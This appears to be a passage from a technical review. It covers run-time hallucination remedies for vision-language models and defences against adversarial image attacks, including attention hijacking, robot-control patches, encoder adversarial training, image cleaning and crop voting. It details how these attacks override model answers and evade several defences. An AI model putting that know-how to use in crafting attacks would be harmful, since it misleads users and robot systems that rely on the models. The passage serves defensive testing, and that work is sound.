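HAVAE lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR rate from 48.2% to 18.2%. The F1 score, which combines how accurately and how completely the descriptions list objects, barely changed. The CHAIR rate fell less on the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, from 27.6% to 22.8%. On Shikra, it fell from 56.8% to 15.8%, but F1 also fell, from 75.4 to 71.8.

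Penalising attention to the inert tokens as well didn't help, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate rose slightly, to between 19.0% and 20.2%. Inert tokens may therefore be more a sign that the model is about to hallucinate than a cause of hallucination.

*SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) uses punctuation marks and conjunctions in the answer as checkpoints, because these tokens often become attention sinks. It reports that 88.4% of hallucination errors occurred within five tokens after a checkpoint. That figure should be compared with the share of correct words in the same range, because checkpoints are common. If every eighth token were a checkpoint, about 70% of the other tokens would fall within that range by chance.

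At each checkpoint, SAGE compares the image regions that receive attention with those that Grad-CAM identifies as influential for the objects just named. If the regions overlap enough, SAGE strengthens the existing attention pattern. Otherwise, it spreads attention more widely.

On LLaVA-1.5, SAGE had a CHAIR rate of 21.3%, compared with 25.7% for the best of six earlier methods. Intervening every ten tokens instead of at checkpoints gave a rate of 39.4%, which is better evidence for using checkpoints than the 88.4% figure. The reported average improvement of 10.65% over the best earlier methods counts three losses as gains, and correcting the signs lowers it to about 7.5%. SAGE increased decoding time by 10.8% and is less useful for short answers, which may contain no checkpoints.

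### Run-time methods under attack

The main experiments with AID, HAVAE and SAGE used ordinary images, so they don't show whether these methods work against an attack. AID's results include the "adversarial" part of POPE, but "adversarial" there means that the questions ask about absent objects that often appear with the ones shown.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested older remedies against their sink-based attack. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's sentences that contained false content when the attack used perturbations of 8/255. OPERA, discussed earlier, penalises attention sinks in the answer. VCD compares the model's predictions for the image with those for a distorted copy, and the last remedy retrains the model to stop writing sooner.

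| Remedy | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 65.1 |
| OPERA | 50.3 | 55.9 |
| VCD | 51.4 | 62.4 |
| Retraining to stop sooner | 43.7 | 52.8 |

The attack raised the error rate with every remedy, and by more with VCD or retraining than with no remedy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that it broke them all. But with OPERA or retraining, the attacked model still made fewer errors than the original model made on clean images. These two remedies kept much of their ordinary benefit but did not remove the effect of the attack.

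They also tried ending the answer just before a sink appeared. This reduced false content but made answers 45% shorter on average and lowered their quality scores by 64%.

### Training a more robust vision encoder

Adversarial training teaches the vision encoder to produce nearly the same image tokens for an altered image as for the clean original. If it works, the language model never receives the keys and values the attacker designed, so its attention needs no correction.

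*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* applied this approach to OpenVLA, the robot-control model. It fine-tuned the encoder to minimise

$$\beta\,\|E(x)-E_0(x)\|^2 + (1-\beta)\,\|E(x_p)-E_0(x)\|^2$$

where $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E$ the new one, $x$ a clean image and $x_p$ the same image with an adversarial patch. The first term preserves the encoder's output for clean images, and the second pulls its output for patched images towards the clean version. The study gave the two terms equal weight and left the language model unchanged.

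The table shows the percentage of simulated robot tasks that failed, averaged over the four LIBERO task sets. The encoder was trained on patches from the EDPA attack and did not see the older attacks, UPA and UADA, in training.

| Patch | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| EDPA | 100 | 65.8 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |

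With the defence, performance on clean images fell by only about 1.5 points, and the model also resisted the two unfamiliar attacks better. But EDPA still caused failure rates from 39% to 91%, depending on the task set. After fine-tuning, a noise patch of the same size did almost no harm, so occlusion can explain few of the remaining failures.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the attacker recomputed the patches against the fine-tuned encoder. If the attacker didn't, the results may overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the defence. The paper also includes attention maps only for the original model, so the lower failure rates don't show that fine-tuning reduced attention capture.

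The training objective has another possible drawback. When a patch hides an object, the second term trains the encoder to produce that object's features even though the object isn't visible in the image, which the paper acknowledges could harm the encoder.

The same approach can protect the encoder of an ordinary VLM if the encoder is trained on faint perturbations instead of patches. The tester should then attack the whole VLM, because an attack on its final reply may exploit small differences that remain after the encoder's training. Protection against perturbations of one size may not extend to larger ones or to visible patches. A robust encoder also can't be expected to stop clearly readable text in an image from misleading the model. Removing the attention heads that carry written words targets that problem, though it helped CLIP much more than full VLMs.

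A smaller change is to add a few learned tokens to the encoder and train them to absorb the effect of adversarial noise, leaving the other parameters fixed. These tokens would have to keep the ordinary image tokens stable as well as draw attention away from the noise, because even a strong attention sink only slightly raises the lead an attacker needs. A tester can check for this stability by letting the attacker optimise against the added tokens too, then comparing the ordinary image tokens for clean and attacked images.

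### Cleaning the image and comparing answers

Denoising, compression and resizing are meant to destroy the perturbation while keeping the visible content. They need no access to the model, but they can blur small print and other details that the user asks about. In the earlier tests, Attention Hijacking usually survived compression and added noise. Those tests may understate the risk, because an attacker who expects a particular cleaning step can include it when computing the perturbation.

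Masking suspicious regions is better suited to a patch, which directly changes only a small area, than to a perturbation spread over the whole image, which leaves no clean region to keep. The robot defence described earlier blocked attention to suspicious tokens and, in one set of tasks, recovered most of the task success lost to a patch. Masking may also remove the object the user asked about or a sink that carries useful content, so testers should apply it to clean images too.

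Comparing answers across crops can also defend against a small patch. Suppose a service divides an image into five vertical strips and the patch is narrower than one strip. The patch can touch at most two strips, so the answers from the other three can form a majority. This works only if each of those three strips shows enough of the picture to answer the question, which is unlikely when the question is about how two distant objects relate.

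Majority voting across crops may backfire when a perturbation covers the whole image. If an attack succeeded independently on each of three crops at the 74% rate measured earlier for Attention Hijacking, the majority vote would be wrong 83% of the time. At least one crop would escape the attack in about 60% of cases, so flagging images whose crops disagree is more useful than taking a majority vote. Such flagging is a form of detection, so its false-alarm rate on clean images needs to be measured.

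Rewording the question and comparing the answers has a similar weakness. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary PGD images for InternVL-2.5 often failed on reworded questions, so this check would often detect them. Attention Hijacking images nearly always worked on the rewordings too, so the answers would agree and the check would miss the attack. The check should therefore use unrelated questions that need different answers.

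### When more attention to the image helps the attacker

Increasing attention to the image can reduce hallucinations when the model relies too much on text. If the image is adversarial, the same change may strengthen the attack. Suppose an adversarial image receives 0.80 of an answer token's attention, the question 0.10 and everything else 0.10. Multiplying the image's weight by 1.6 and rescaling the total to 1 raises the image's share to about 0.86 and lowers the question's share to about 0.07.

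HAVAE could have this effect because it boosts attention to every image token, including adversarial ones. If its formula is applied as written, to the final weights without rescaling, the question keeps its weight but the image's contribution still grows.

SAGE could also reinforce attention to an adversarial patch. Grad-CAM identifies regions that influence the output, and a successful patch is likely to be one of them. If the patch also draws attention, the Grad-CAM and attention maps may agree, and SAGE would then strengthen the existing attention pattern. AID carries less of this risk because it cuts some instruction tokens off from the image. But it leaves open the direct route from the image to the answer, which Attention Hijacking strengthens.

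These are predictions based on how the methods work, not measured results. An easy test is to run the same attacked images with each method on and off. The POPE result described earlier shows that attention to the image doesn't guarantee an accurate answer.

Boosting attention to text may preserve a trusted question's influence when the image has been altered, but it could also make a misleading caption more influential. The choice therefore depends on which input the attacker can control, and a service that accepts images from strangers shouldn't boost image attention by default.

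### Choosing a remedy for an image that overrides every question

Suppose an altered street photograph makes a VLM answer "Sorry, I cannot assist with it" to every question. The tester has the clean original, and the model answers questions about it normally. Limiting the length of the reply won't help because it is already short, and boosting attention to the image may make the problem worse.

If the operator controls the model, a robust encoder is the best remedy to try first, because it acts before the altered image reaches the language model. If the operator can't change the model, cleaning the image is the practical alternative, but the earlier results suggest that many attacks would still work.

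The disappearance of the fixed reply isn't enough to show that the remedy worked, because the model might give a different wrong answer. The tester should ask several unrelated questions about each of many images and count both fixed replies and correct answers. This invented example shows two possible results, in percent:

| Test | Fixed reply | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, original encoder | 0 | 80 |
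| Attacked images, original encoder | 96 | 2 |
| Attacked images, robust encoder, good result | 3 | 72 |
| Attacked images, robust encoder, poor result | 3 | 20 |

Both results nearly eliminate the fixed reply, but they restore different amounts of accuracy. When the restoration score introduced earlier is calculated from accuracy instead of probability, it is 90% for the good result (70 of the 78 lost points) and 23% for the poor one (18 points).

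The tester should then run an adaptive test, computing new adversarial images against the robust encoder with several questions and the same perturbation budget. The tester should also measure accuracy on clean images with the robust encoder, since a defense that lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by ten points may do more harm than a rare attack.

Showing that the remedy reduced attention capture also requires measuring the question's attention share at the first answer token, which should return close to its clean value. If the answers recover but the image keeps its unusually high share, the remedy has still worked, probably by changing what the image tokens pass on.
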